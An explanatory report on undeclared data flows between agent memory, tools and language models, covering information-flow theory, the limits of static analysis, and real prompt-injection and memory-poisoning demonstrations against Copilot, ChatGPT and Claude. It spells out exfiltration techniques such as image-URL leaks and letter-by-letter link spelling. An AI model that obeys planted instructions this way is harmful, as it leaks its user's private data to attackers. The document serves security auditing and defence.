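# Implicit information flows between agent memory, tools and language models, and why they are hard to audit

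## What moves between an agent's memory, its tools and its language model?

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop to choose which tools to call and with what arguments. A tool is a function that the program runs when the model outputs a call to it, such as a web search, a shell command or a function that sends an email. The rest of the program, called the harness, is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls and manages stored text. Text constantly passes between these parts, often without any statement in the agent's source code that declares it. An *implicit flow* here is any movement of data or influence that the source code doesn't declare.

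Agents read mail, browse the web and sometimes spend money. They can leak a private detail in a message to a stranger, or let a sentence on a web page influence a payment. An auditor checking for either problem has to establish whether a particular piece of text influenced a particular action, which is hard because of the way agents work.

### One errand, call by call

An imaginary household assistant can read and send email, write to a calendar and keep notes. Its owner types, "Find out from the plumber's email when he can come, and put the visit in my calendar."

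The harness starts by building the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call. The owner's sentence is a small part of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the model in OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI receives before the user's first message: a system message whose content OpenAI's server controls, the definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a description of file permissions and network access, further instructions collected from several sources, and the current working directory. Each message has a role, and the roles rank in priority from system through developer and user down to assistant. However, a message's role doesn't reliably show where the message came from. Codex gives the "user" role to the collected instructions and also to the note about the working directory, which the harness itself writes.

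The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a mail search for "plumber". The harness runs the search, appends the text of the email to the context and calls the model again with the whole context. This time the model requests a calendar entry for Tuesday at nine. The harness creates the entry, appends the confirmation and calls the model again. The model then writes a final message that the visit is booked, which ends the loop.

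In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with the whole previous prompt, unchanged. Bolin explains that this lets the server reuse earlier computation. It also keeps everything in the input, so an email that the agent read at the first step is still there at the fortieth. The exception is compaction, when a conversation grows too long for the model and the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

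Every item in the context can affect every later output. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents the context at any step as the concatenation of all earlier inputs, outputs and reasoning, and the model generates its next words from that whole sequence. The plumber's email signature almost certainly made no difference to the calendar entry, but the call that produced the entry received the signature along with everything else, and the harness's log of that call does not show which parts the model used.

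Before it finishes, the assistant saves a note: plumber comes mornings only, gate code 4471. A memory store is any place where an agent keeps text for later calls, and it can be very plain. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, allow for a text buffer, a table of keys and values, a graph, or a vector database, which finds entries by similarity of meaning. They describe three operations on it. Formation turns what happened during a task into candidate entries. Evolution merges entries, resolves conflicts between them and throws some away. Retrieval picks out entries that look relevant to the situation at hand. The agent's next action is then

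a = π(o, m, Q)

where o is what the agent currently observes, m is what retrieval returned, Q is the task, and π is the policy, in practice the model. Memory enters that formula beside the observation and the task, as one more argument. Formation and evolution may also both rewrite text, so a stored entry need not match any sentence in the material it came from.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a memory of this sort. At the start of every conversation, it loads notes the model wrote and instruction files the user wrote. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the model treats both as context, not as enforced configuration. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a user has to install a separate check in the harness.

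Three weeks later, the owner asks the household assistant to arrange a visit from an electrician. Retrieval returns the plumber note, and the assistant includes the gate code in its email. The owner may or may not be glad of that. The code moved from an earlier email into a note, then into a new context, and then into the email to the electrician, though the owner didn't ask for any of these transfers.

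### Tools from outside

The assistant's mail and calendar tools may well come from other companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting such tools to an agent. Its maintainers report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. MCP's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the host, which opens one client for each server it connects to. A server is a program that offers tools, resources (data such as file contents or database records) and prompts (reusable templates).

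The client first asks the server for a list of its tools and receives a name, a description and an input format for each. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. A server's operator can therefore add text to the model's context through a tool's description, even if the agent never calls that tool. When the model requests a tool, the host forwards the call and adds the result to the conversation. In the documentation's example, a call for the weather in San Francisco returns a sentence reporting 68°F and light winds. The standard lets developers decide how their application uses the model and manages the context.

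Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history. This protects against a server that would otherwise read too much, but text from different servers still ends up in the same context. If that context holds results from a mail server and a calendar server, the model can copy words from one into a call to the other. The design makes the host responsible for controlling these transfers, but the model writes the arguments that carry the text.

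The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol retired protocol-level sessions, which had let a server recognise successive calls as belonging together (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs continuity now has a tool issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument in a later call. The maintainers found this better than hiding the state in the transport, because the model can see the handle and carry it between tools. An auditor can also see the handle as an ordinary value in the call's arguments. However, the two calls are now linked through text that a model generated, where a program would have used a variable.

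The same openness makes *indirect prompt injection* possible. In this attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a database entry, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. In the threat model of Cai and colleagues, the attacker can publish and send things but has no access to the agent's own instructions, the model's weights or the machine. The attack needs no software bug, because the harness is designed to put what the agent reads into the same context as the user's request.

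### How security research defines a flow

Computer scientists developed a vocabulary for this kind of problem half a century ago, for programs without language models. A *source* is a point where secret or untrusted data enters. A *sink* is an operation where the arrival of such data matters, like sending an email or running code. A *taint label* travels with a piece of data and records where it came from. *Provenance* is the record of a piece of information's origin and everything that has happened to it since. Other fields use different terms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a retrieved passage is evidence to people who study citation, context to people who build retrieval systems and a taint source to people who work on security.

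The standard theory of labels comes from Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which gives each object that holds data a security class. A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from an input of class A and an input of class B. For the rules to be consistent, → has to be transitive, because a program that may copy a to b and b to c can already move the contents of a to c. Consistency also requires that a result be at least as sensitive as each of its inputs, and that any object allowed to receive both inputs separately be allowed to receive their combination. These two requirements make A ⊕ B the least upper bound, or join, of A and B. If there are finitely many classes, including a lowest one, they form a lattice.

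Denning's example is a system with medical, financial and criminal records. Each class is a subset of these three properties. Medical information may flow only into objects whose class includes "medical", and a mixture of medical and financial information only into objects whose class includes both.

That lattice covers secrecy. The same algebra works for integrity, which is whether data deserves trust. Trusted data may flow into a place meant for untrusted data but not the other way round, and the join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. A system can attach both kinds of label, so that the gate code is private and trusted, while a stranger's newsletter is public and untrusted. A context that holds the two is private *and* untrusted, because the join takes the more restrictive value of each label. Denning's rule gives the output of any function the join of all its inputs' classes, and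 a model call is a function of its entire context. Anything the household assistant writes with both texts in its context is therefore labelled "private, untrusted", even a calendar entry unrelated to either. This spread of labels to data that the labelled input never affected is called *label creep*, and it makes the rule, though sound, close to useless here unless someone refines it.

A flow need not involve copying. The assignment `y = x` moves information in the obvious way, and Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, call that an explicit flow. They contrast it with this program, where x is either 0 or 1:

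`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

If x is 0, the branch runs and sets y to 0. If x is 1, the branch does not run and y stays 1. Either way y ends up equal to x, although no statement copies x. Denning and Denning call this an implicit flow. It is harder to detect when x is 1, because the program reveals x by skipping the branch. A monitor that tracks only executed assignments records only that y received the constant 1.

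Their remedy was to check the program before it ran. When the compiler reaches an `if`, it finds every variable that the branches could set and verifies that information of the condition's class may flow into all of them. The check is conservative, so it can count flows that never happen. In the program `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`, the assignment can never run, yet the check still counts a flow from z to y. An exact check is impossible because it would solve the halting problem. Denning's earlier paper describes Fenton's run-time alternative, in which the machine keeps a class for the program's current position, raises it on entering a branch and restores it on leaving.

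Both devices work only if the start and end of a branch are identifiable. An agent's code contains no `if` for the choice between answering the plumber and ignoring him. The model makes that choice inside a single call, which could result in the use of any tool on its list. The text that decided the choice then stays in the context, so there is no later point at which the harness can safely restore the old label.

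### Noninterference, or comparing two runs

A definition that does not mention branches or variables at all suits agents better. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, say that one group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. Let w be any sequence of commands by any users. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees after the system has carried out w, and purge(w) for the same sequence with every command by the first group, G, deleted. Then G does not interfere with a second group G′ exactly when

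view(u, w) = view(u, purge(w)) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Suppose Alice creates a file and Bob then tries to open it. He gets the reply "permission denied". If the system had never received Alice's command, he would have gotten "no such file". Alice interferes with Bob because her command changes the reply he gets. He learns that the file exists, even though he receives none of its contents.

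The same comparison works for the household assistant. An auditor can run it once with a stranger's email in the inbox and once with neutral text in its place, then compare the calls to the sending tool. If the calls differ, the email may have influenced them, but models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs with identical input can also differ. A strict test therefore compares the probability of each action with and without the email, and estimating those probabilities takes many runs. Even in a deterministic system, where one differing pair of runs can show interference, no number of matching pairs proves its absence, because the definition covers every possible sequence.

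Full noninterference would also be undesirable in an agent, because the assistant works only if the calendar entry depends on the plumber's email. For agents, the formula is most useful as a definition of when a flow exists. Someone must decide separately whether a given flow is acceptable.

Goguen and Meseguer proposed their definition partly because they objected that methods chaining together every potential flow leave the analyst with many cases that cannot occur. An agent's context is about the worst setting for such chaining, because the context connects every source the agent has read to every sink it can reach.

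### Two things people mean by "implicit"

Papers on agents use "implicit" in two easily confused senses. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) apply it to links that a software framework creates, or framework-induced dependencies. For example, when a developer attaches a session object to an agent with one keyword, the framework loads and saves the conversation on every run, although no function in the developer's code passes the stored text to the model. Cai and colleagues stay closer to Denning and Denning, using "implicit" for information that influences a decision without leaving copied data behind.

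Framework-induced dependencies and implicit flows in the 1977 sense can each occur without the other. If a framework silently loads an old session and the model copies the gate code from it into an email, the link is invisible in the developer's code, but the flow is explicit in the 1977 sense. If a developer avoids frameworks and writes every memory read by hand, there are no framework-induced dependencies, but a stranger's email can still influence the model's choice of tool. The distinction matters for auditing because a reader who knows the framework well can find the first kind of link in the source code, while the second kind does not appear there. From here on, this report uses "implicit flow" for both kinds and "control influence" for the narrower 1977 sense.

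Cai and colleagues, who built a tracing tool named NeuroTaint, sort the flows from a source to a sink into three classes. This division is useful, and we use it here with slightly plainer names.

*Content propagation* means that information from a source reappears in a later output or tool argument, copied or reworded. For example, a user asks an agent to tell her sister how the hospital appointment went. The agent reads the consultant's letter and emails the sister the diagnosis in everyday language, so a search for the letter's exact wording would miss it.

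*Control influence* means that information from a source changes which action the agent takes, or whether it takes one, without appearing in the action's arguments. Suppose a user gives his agent an amount and an account number and asks it to pay the deposit if the landlord has agreed to the lease. The landlord's email says yes, and the agent makes the transfer. Every value in the transfer came from the user, but the agent would not have made it without the email. As with the program above, information flows even when the agent takes no action. Someone who knows about the instruction but sees only the bank statement can learn from a missing payment that the landlord had not agreed.

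Pure cases like that one are probably rarer in attacks than the definition suggests, because an attacker who wants data delivered usually has to name a destination. Cai and colleagues illustrate control influence with a poisoned search result that diverts the agent's findings to an outside web address. Their definition requires that no fragment of the source appear in the tool call's arguments, but the address appears in both the search result and the tool call, so some content propagated as well.

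*Delayed reuse* means that the agent stores information in one step or session and the information affects an action in a later one. A single flow can be both delayed reuse and one of the other two classes, because delayed reuse describes how the information reaches the action, while content propagation and control influence describe its effect there. For example, in March a mother mentions that her son is allergic to nuts, and the agent makes a note. In June she asks it to order a birthday cake. The agent may write "nut allergy" on the order form, which is content propagation, or it may just avoid the almond cake, which is control influence. In the second case, the order form holds no trace of the allergy, and the conversation in which the mother mentioned it ended in March.

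## Why does the source code not show these flows?

Reviewers usually trace data through a program by following it from one statement to the next. That method fails on much agent code, which consists largely of declarations. The developer lists the agents, tools and memory stores, and a framework (a library that runs the loop, calls the model and passes tool results back to it) determines how data moves between them.

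Wang and colleagues give a short example in *AgentFlow*, written in the style of the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents. A research agent can search the web, and a second agent can send email. The user asks for a search for recent updates and a notification to Alice. Condensed, the program is:

```python
session = SQLiteSession("ResearchMem", "mem.db")

@function_tool
def web_search(query): ...

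send_email = HostedMCPTool(server_url=..., require_approval="always")

ops_agent = Agent(instructions=..., tools=[send_email])

research_agent = Agent(instructions=..., tools=[web_search],
                       handoffs=[ops_agent])

Runner.run(research_agent, user_request, session=session)
```

### What the framework makes of each line

The search tool looks like an ordinary Python function with the decorator `@function_tool` above it. A decorator passes the function below it to other code, in this case the SDK, which registers the function as a tool. The SDK takes the tool's name from the function's name, the input format from its arguments, and the description from its docstring, the text in which programmers document a function (developers can override the name and description). Both the docstring and the search results then enter the model's context. A developer who rewords the docstring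 therefore changes the model's input, although the edit looks like a documentation fix in code review.

The code for the email tool contains a server address and an approval setting, but no function body. OpenAI's *Model context protocol (MCP)* page recommends this class of tool when OpenAI's service should call the remote server on the model's behalf. The text of the email therefore reaches the mail server without any call in the developer's program. The approval setting is one of the few lines whose effect is clear from the code, and it requires someone to approve each email. That person can catch a wrong recipient, but the finished call doesn't record which web page its wording came from. Approval is also optional, and OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* page gives "never" as the default in the JavaScript version of the SDK.

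The two `tools` lists look like configuration, but they settle which tools each agent can exchange text with.

`handoffs=[ops_agent]` adds `ops_agent` to another agent's list of handoffs. The SDK presents the handoff to the model as a tool whose name begins with `transfer_to_`. If the model calls it, the second agent takes over and sees the entire previous conversation, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs* page. Every earlier search result therefore reaches the agent that can send email. A developer can prevent this with an input filter, and OpenAI supplies one that strips tool calls from the history. Because the whole history passes by default, a reviewer would have to notice that the filter argument is missing.

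The last line passes the session object as a keyword argument, which makes the framework load and save the conversation on every run. According to OpenAI's *Sessions* page, the saved history includes tool calls. If someone runs the program on Monday and again on Friday with an unrelated request, Friday's context includes Monday's history. A different agent, perhaps in a different file, can use the same session. In OpenAI's example, a support agent and a billing agent share one.

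A sentence on a web page can pass through `web_search` into the research agent's context, through the handoff into the second agent's context, and then into an email to Alice. But no line of the program passes a search result to the email tool. The program never calls `web_search` or `send_email`, and it has no variable that holds a search result. It starts the agents with a single call to `Runner.run`, whose arguments are an agent, a request and a session.

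These links are the framework-induced dependencies introduced earlier. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways information can pass from one agent to another. One agent can send it directly, in a message, a task result or a handoff, or it can write to a shared object that the other agent reads. In the second case, the code that creates each agent need not mention the other.

### Where a taint analyser stops

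A taint analyser marks a value at a source and follows it through assignments, function arguments and return values until it reaches a sink or there are no more links to follow. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes three common static analysis tools: Bandit runs security checks on a program's syntax tree, Semgrep matches rules against the syntax of the code, and CodeQL follows data across functions. All three work on links that the programming language defines.

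Even an analyser that follows data across functions stops almost immediately on the example program. If an auditor marks the return value of `web_search` as untrusted, the analyser looks for the function's callers and finds none. Tracing backwards from the email tool fails in the same way.

An obvious fix is to tell the analyser to treat the model as a function whose output carries the taint of its input. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, tried this with Pysa, a taint analyser for Python. They took ten real agents and made 14 variants, each with one or two planted paths through which a secret could leak. They broke each path into seven facts, such as which function reads the secret, which calls it passes through and how it leaves, and gave half marks for partial answers. Pysa scored 0.342 out of 1 without this fix and 0.225 with it. Semgrep, another analyser, scored 0.265. *ACaM*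 attributes Pysa's drop to noise from the added function, which is what one would expect from label creep. The scores may also be low partly because the marking scheme includes facts, such as which tool the agent first invokes, that a general-purpose analyser isn't designed to report.

Data can also flow between tools through shared state. In a small example from the same paper, a news tool keeps its access token in a shared dictionary, and a second tool sends that dictionary to a server that stores the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless alone. Neither calls the other, so the token leaks only if the model happens to call the news tool before the preferences tool. The token also never enters the model's context. The news tool returns headlines and the preferences tool returns the word "synced", so a reviewer who read the whole conversation would not find the token in it.

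### Text that is not in the repository

The `instructions` in the example are blank. In a working agent, the harness often assembles them at run time from templates, user input, retrieved notes and files, and it may not record which text came from which source. A reviewer of the code can see the template but not the text that will fill it.

Coding agents also read memory files, which are plain-language instructions stored in a project's folder. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) found that about one in seven pairs of completions differed in security. The gains and losses cancelled out, and with only one completion per task, the study couldn't establish that the files had caused the differences. Two of the tested models, Qwen and DeepSeek, rarely named the file in their final message, so a developer who read only that message would usually not learn that the file had played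 a part. The paper recommends reviewing memory files as carefully as code and keeping changes to them visible.

With remote tools, the text missing from the source code is on someone else's server, and the developer's repository holds only that server's address. OpenAI's service fetches the list of tools from the server while the agent is running. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* explains that the service won't fetch the list again as long as the list remains in the model's context.

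Tool descriptions enter the context even for tools that the agent never calls, so one tool's description can affect calls to another. The security company CrowdStrike gives a hypothetical case in *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026). The description of a tool for calculating metrics includes an instruction to copy any emailed report to an outside address. The agent later sends a report with a separate, thoroughly reviewed email tool and adds the address. The metrics tool never sends email and nobody has changed the email tool, so inspecting the code of either doesn't reveal the problem. A server's operator can also alter a tool weeks after a team has approved it. CrowdStrike notes that such changes happen outside the codebase and routine review, and recommends pinning tool versions and requiring signatures on descriptions.

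A tool's description may also be wrong. The model chooses tools by their descriptions and never sees their code. Earlier studies cited by Santra and colleagues found that the descriptions and code of MCP tools diverged in 10% to 13% of cases. A reviewer can check a local tool's code against its description, but often can't see the code of a remote tool.

### How many flows a small change adds

Suppose that an agent has four tools that read (mail, web pages, files and a calendar) and three that act (sending email, making payments and editing the calendar), all in one context. Whatever a reading tool returns may influence any later call to an acting tool, which allows

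4 × 3 = 12 flows.

A developer now adds one memory store that the agent can both read and write. The store counts on both sides, so the total becomes

5 × 4 = 20 flows.

Four of the eight new flows run from the reading tools into memory, and three run from memory to the acting tools. The last runs from memory back into memory, as when the agent rewrites an old note. With *r* reading tools and *a* acting tools, a new store adds *r* + *a* + 1 flows, so the same line of code adds more flows to an agent with many tools than to one with few. The store also makes delayed reuse possible for each of the original 12 flows.

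Reviewers mostly work from a diff, which shows the lines that have changed. The diff for this change might contain little more than `session=session`. The seven tools that this line connects to memory are unchanged, so they don't appear in the diff.

A handoff can create more flows with a smaller code change. If one agent has the four reading tools and another has the three acting tools, with separate contexts and no shared state, no information flows between the two sets. Adding one entry to a `handoffs` list creates all 12 flows if the handoff keeps the default of passing on the full conversation.

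These counts cover possible flows, most of which will be harmless or never occur. Santra and colleagues make the same worst-case assumption in their analyser, which treats every tool the model can call as a possible reader of any tool output that has entered the context. The seven-tool agent is close to typical, since the 43 public agents they collected had about 6.2 tools on average. The count is too low in one respect because it ignores tool descriptions. A tool that only acts is still a source of text if an outsider writes its description.

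### How scanners and reviewers perform on agent code

In published tests on agent software, conventional scanners missed most known flaws, although the tests covered much more than hidden flows. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used security advisories for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own machine. Of 217 advisories held back for testing, Semgrep's commercial version detected 21.7%, CodeQL detected 13.8%, and the two together detected 31.3%. The scoring was generous, because any warning in a file that the eventual fix changed counted as a detection. Many of the flaws were ordinary, such as a missing permission check or a file path that leads outside its intended folder.

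Rules written for agents raised detection to 66.8% with Semgrep and 75.1% with CodeQL. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from using rules designed for conventional web applications. But the new rules also produced many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues ran their rules on the current OpenClaw code and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six were real.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) is more relevant to undeclared links, because ten of its 42 annotated vulnerabilities are in MCP configuration. Semgrep and Bandit detected none of those ten, since both treat the configuration files as opaque data. Over the whole set, Semgrep detected 23.8% and Bandit 29.7%. Neither raised any false alarms, which could mislead a team that takes a lack of warnings as a good sign. The test set came from the developers of a competing scanner, so the exact percentages call for some caution,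 but a tool that doesn't interpret a configuration file will not find a dangerous permission in it.

There is less evidence on reviewers, and the most relevant results concern AI reviewers. Santra and colleagues gave two Claude models the agents with planted leaks, and both scored about 0.9, far above the scanners. The models could usually identify the secret and where it leaked, but about 40% of the time they failed to give the full sequence of calls in between. This suggests that a capable reader with all the source code can find many such leaks, at least when the whole path is in that code. These results don't show how well the same reader would do with only a diff.

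*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on general bugs. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated that the code worked as intended. The file that reveals a hidden flow may not be part of the change, so I expect diff review to do worse on hidden flows, although this benchmark did not test them.

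### What a declaration leaves out

Frameworks do declare their components, and these declarations are useful. A reviewer who knows the Agents SDK can read the example program in a few minutes and draw the path from the web to Alice's inbox. Finding every route from the network to the mail function in a sizeable conventional program could take far longer. A developer can also write some limits into the code, such as the input filter on a handoff or the `allowed_tools` setting, which restricts the remote tools an agent can discover and call, according to OpenAI's *MCP connections* page. Wang and colleagues build their analysis on such declarations.

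Inventories of AI components can omit the connections between them. Wang and colleagues ran several tools that produce such inventories on 100 projects. Trusera's tool returned 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, with no links between them. Cisco's returned 141 entries and 22 links. For the example program, an inventory that lists a search tool, an email tool and a session is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if no handoff connected the two agents.

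Many declarations are also less tidy than the example. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) notes that wrappers, plugins and functions registered while the program is running can hide the relevant relationships. Cui's analyser examined 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 operations that might be sensitive, such as running a command or contacting a server. It recovered evidence of where the input came from for 41% of them. Some of the others may have no outside input, and the figure doesn't distinguish those from the ones the analyser missed.

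Even a complete set of declarations would not show which call the model will choose next. In the example program, the declarations are the same whether the research agent hands over after one search, after ten or never. They are also the same whether or not Alice gets an email, which may depend on the wording of a web page even if the email repeats none of it.

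## Have such flows leaked data from deployed products?

In demonstrations, security researchers have used undeclared flows to get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude. The vendors have since blocked the routes the researchers used. There is much less evidence of harm to real victims, although some companies and criminals have begun to plant text for other people's agents to read.

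### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Before Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question, it searches their mailbox, files and chat history and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could exploit this search to steal data with a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is their account of the discovery.

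The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts because it read like instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI. It covered many everyday topics, such as onboarding and leave, so that searches on any of them might return it. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those topics, the email entered the model's context. Its text instructed the model to put the most sensitive information in the context into the web address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the browser sent out that information when it requested the image.

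Two other safeguards failed. Copilot removed external links from its answers but missed links written in an alternative format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received.

Microsoft doesn't publish Copilot's code, so the last column of this table is an inference from Ravia's description.

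| Hop | What moves the text | Does code declare it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker to mailbox | Ordinary email delivery | Yes |
| Mailbox to context | Copilot's search | Yes, though not which emails it will return |
| Context to image address | The model | No |
| Image address to Teams | The browser | Yes, as the loading of an image |
| Teams to attacker's server | A preview service | Yes, as the fetching of a preview |

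The declared hops are all ordinary features. The private data and the attacker's address came together only in the third hop, inside the model call. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning untrusted text made the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

The email also asked the recipient never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the sources it mentioned. An auditor who relied on those sources would have missed the email that caused the leak.

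Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes two changes. Copilot began to strip the overlooked type of link, along with embedded images, from incoming outside content, which blocked the route the researchers had used to get data out. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain situations. This second change interrupts the flow itself, but it also makes Copilot ignore some emails that the user needs.

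A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another way to get data out of Copilot through an image. The attack started with a link to Microsoft's own site that contained a request to Copilot. When the user clicked it, Copilot treated the request as a prompt, searched the mailbox and wrote the subject line of an email into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into plain text only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image. This time the approved domain belonged to Bing, whose image search fetched the attacker's address. Subject lines can include login codes, which could help an attacker take over an account.

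Microsoft patched SearchLeak too. It differed from EchoLeak in its entry point, the filter that failed and the forwarding service, but in both cases the model copied private text into a URL. Varonis advises security teams to review every approved domain that fetches URLs on request. That is sensible, but an attacker needs only one domain that the team missed.

Willison (2025) writes in a short commentary that the same general kind of leak had already appeared in a dozen products. He attributes it to a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. On that view, removing any one of the three would prevent the leak. But an assistant that answers questions about its owner's email can't avoid the first two, which helps explain why vendors keep working on the ways data can be sent out.

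### ChatGPT's memory

EchoLeak worked only when Copilot's search happened to return the email. In an earlier attack on ChatGPT, the planted text went into the assistant's memory and affected every new conversation. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on a security research blog, describes how the attack worked in the macOS app in 2024.

The user asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contained hidden instructions. The model followed them and used its memory tool to store a further instruction. ChatGPT loaded that memory into later conversations, where the model added an invisible image to its replies and put the user's messages in the image's address. When the app requested the image, it sent those messages to the attacker. The leak could continue long after the user had closed the page.

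Code has to declare product features such as the memory tool and the loading of memories, but it did not have to declare the data flow from the web page to memory. That flow existed because the model could read the page and call the memory tool in the same context.

The blog's author had reported leaks through images in April 2023. That December, OpenAI introduced a check on whether an address was safe to display, but it ran in the app on the user's device and was at first only in the web version. The macOS and Android apps later shipped without it. When the author reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. The author demonstrated the full leak in June, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

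That fix stopped the app from sending messages out through images, but according to the post, web pages could still write to memory. An attacker could therefore plant a false fact and influence the assistant's later answers, even without getting any data back. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* still listed ChatGPT among the products on which this had been demonstrated, along with Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

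### Spelling out a memory through links

In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) got private data out of Claude's chat assistant using a tool that could only read web pages. Claude summarized the user's recent conversations each day and added the summary to every new conversation. It could also search the full conversation history. Paul's attack combined this memory with the ability to browse.

Anthropic had anticipated the obvious version of the attack. When Paul asked Claude to visit an address containing his name, the tool refused. It effectively checked each address's provenance, accepting only those that appeared in the user's message, in search results or as a link on a page Claude had already fetched.

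Paul got around it with a website where every page linked to a separate page for each letter of the alphabet and for a hyphen. The site posed as a coffee shop whose security check required AI assistants to identify their users. Claude followed the links that spelled Paul's name, and his server recorded each request. By the end of the demonstration, the server had also received the name of his employer and his home town, a common answer to security questions, although the conversation looked normal.

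Every address really had come from a fetched page, so the check worked as designed. The private information was in Claude's choice of links, much as the choice of branch reveals x in Denning and Denning's program. With 27 links on each page, a choice can convey up to

log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits,

so ten requests can transmit about 47 bits, or one ten-character name.

The code defined the daily summary, the browsing tool and the rules for addresses, but no link between the summary and the choice of page. Another check on where addresses came from would not have revealed that link.

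A week after Paul's post, Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« Les gens leur confient tout », on décortique la faille* that Anthropic had fixed the leak. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* later reported, in August 2026, that the Claude chat assistant now shares its memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for carrying out tasks on a computer. By default, memory is on and excludes sensitive subjects such as health and religion. This exclusion limits what a future leak could expose, but Anthropic's examples of sensitive subjects do not include a name, an employer or a home town.

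### A package that rewrote Claude Code's notes

Cisco's demonstration of MemoryTrap, which it found in Claude Code, begins with ordinary malicious software. The user asks the agent to set up a project from an unfamiliar repository. Claude Code offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. One package contains an installation script that overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. The script also changes a global setting so that text chosen by the attacker enters the context before each prompt.

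In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, which gave text from a stranger's package more authority than the user's messages. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin each response with a certain phrase, and the model complied every time. Cisco then planted bad security advice. When asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended a source file that would be included in the project's version history, and gave no warning.

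No data left the machine in this demonstration. A user who followed the advice would have exposed the key to anyone who could read the repository.

Code carried out most of the steps. The package's script wrote the memory files and the harness loaded them, so the model only had to turn their contents into advice. Even so, a reviewer of the user's project would have seen little evidence of the flow, because the script was inside a dependency and the memory files were in the user's home directory, and neither would normally appear in a diff.

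From version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer puts user memories in the system prompt. It still loads its notes as context, so the change reduced their authority without removing the flow. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a member of the Cisco team calls the change "the right fix for the path we found" and argues that many other agents may trust their stored text too readily.

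Anthropic told Cisco that it considers the user of the machine fully trusted. On this view, scripts that run with the user's permissions are allowed to change memories and settings, and users are responsible for vetting what they install. A good argument for this position is that a malicious script with those permissions could often steal the keys directly. But the planted notes can remain after the package is removed, and the user receives them as advice from an agent they already trust.

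### Use by real attackers

The researchers reported no victims in any of these cases. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral found no reports of its use in real attacks. But victims would have had trouble noticing the leak, which looked at most like a broken image, so outsiders depend largely on Microsoft's assurance.

Laboratory tests of memory attacks, such as those reported in The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), had no real victims either. In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most examples came from researchers.

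The best evidence of real use so far comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional memories. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses, including one that sold security products. Many of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, with instructions to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

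The company's text arrives through the box where the user normally types, so the assistant receives it as the user's own request. If the assistant stores the text, it can influence a recommendation weeks later. Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't give a success rate. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in Copilot. This is evidence that outsiders try to influence memory, but it doesn't show that they have stolen data through it.

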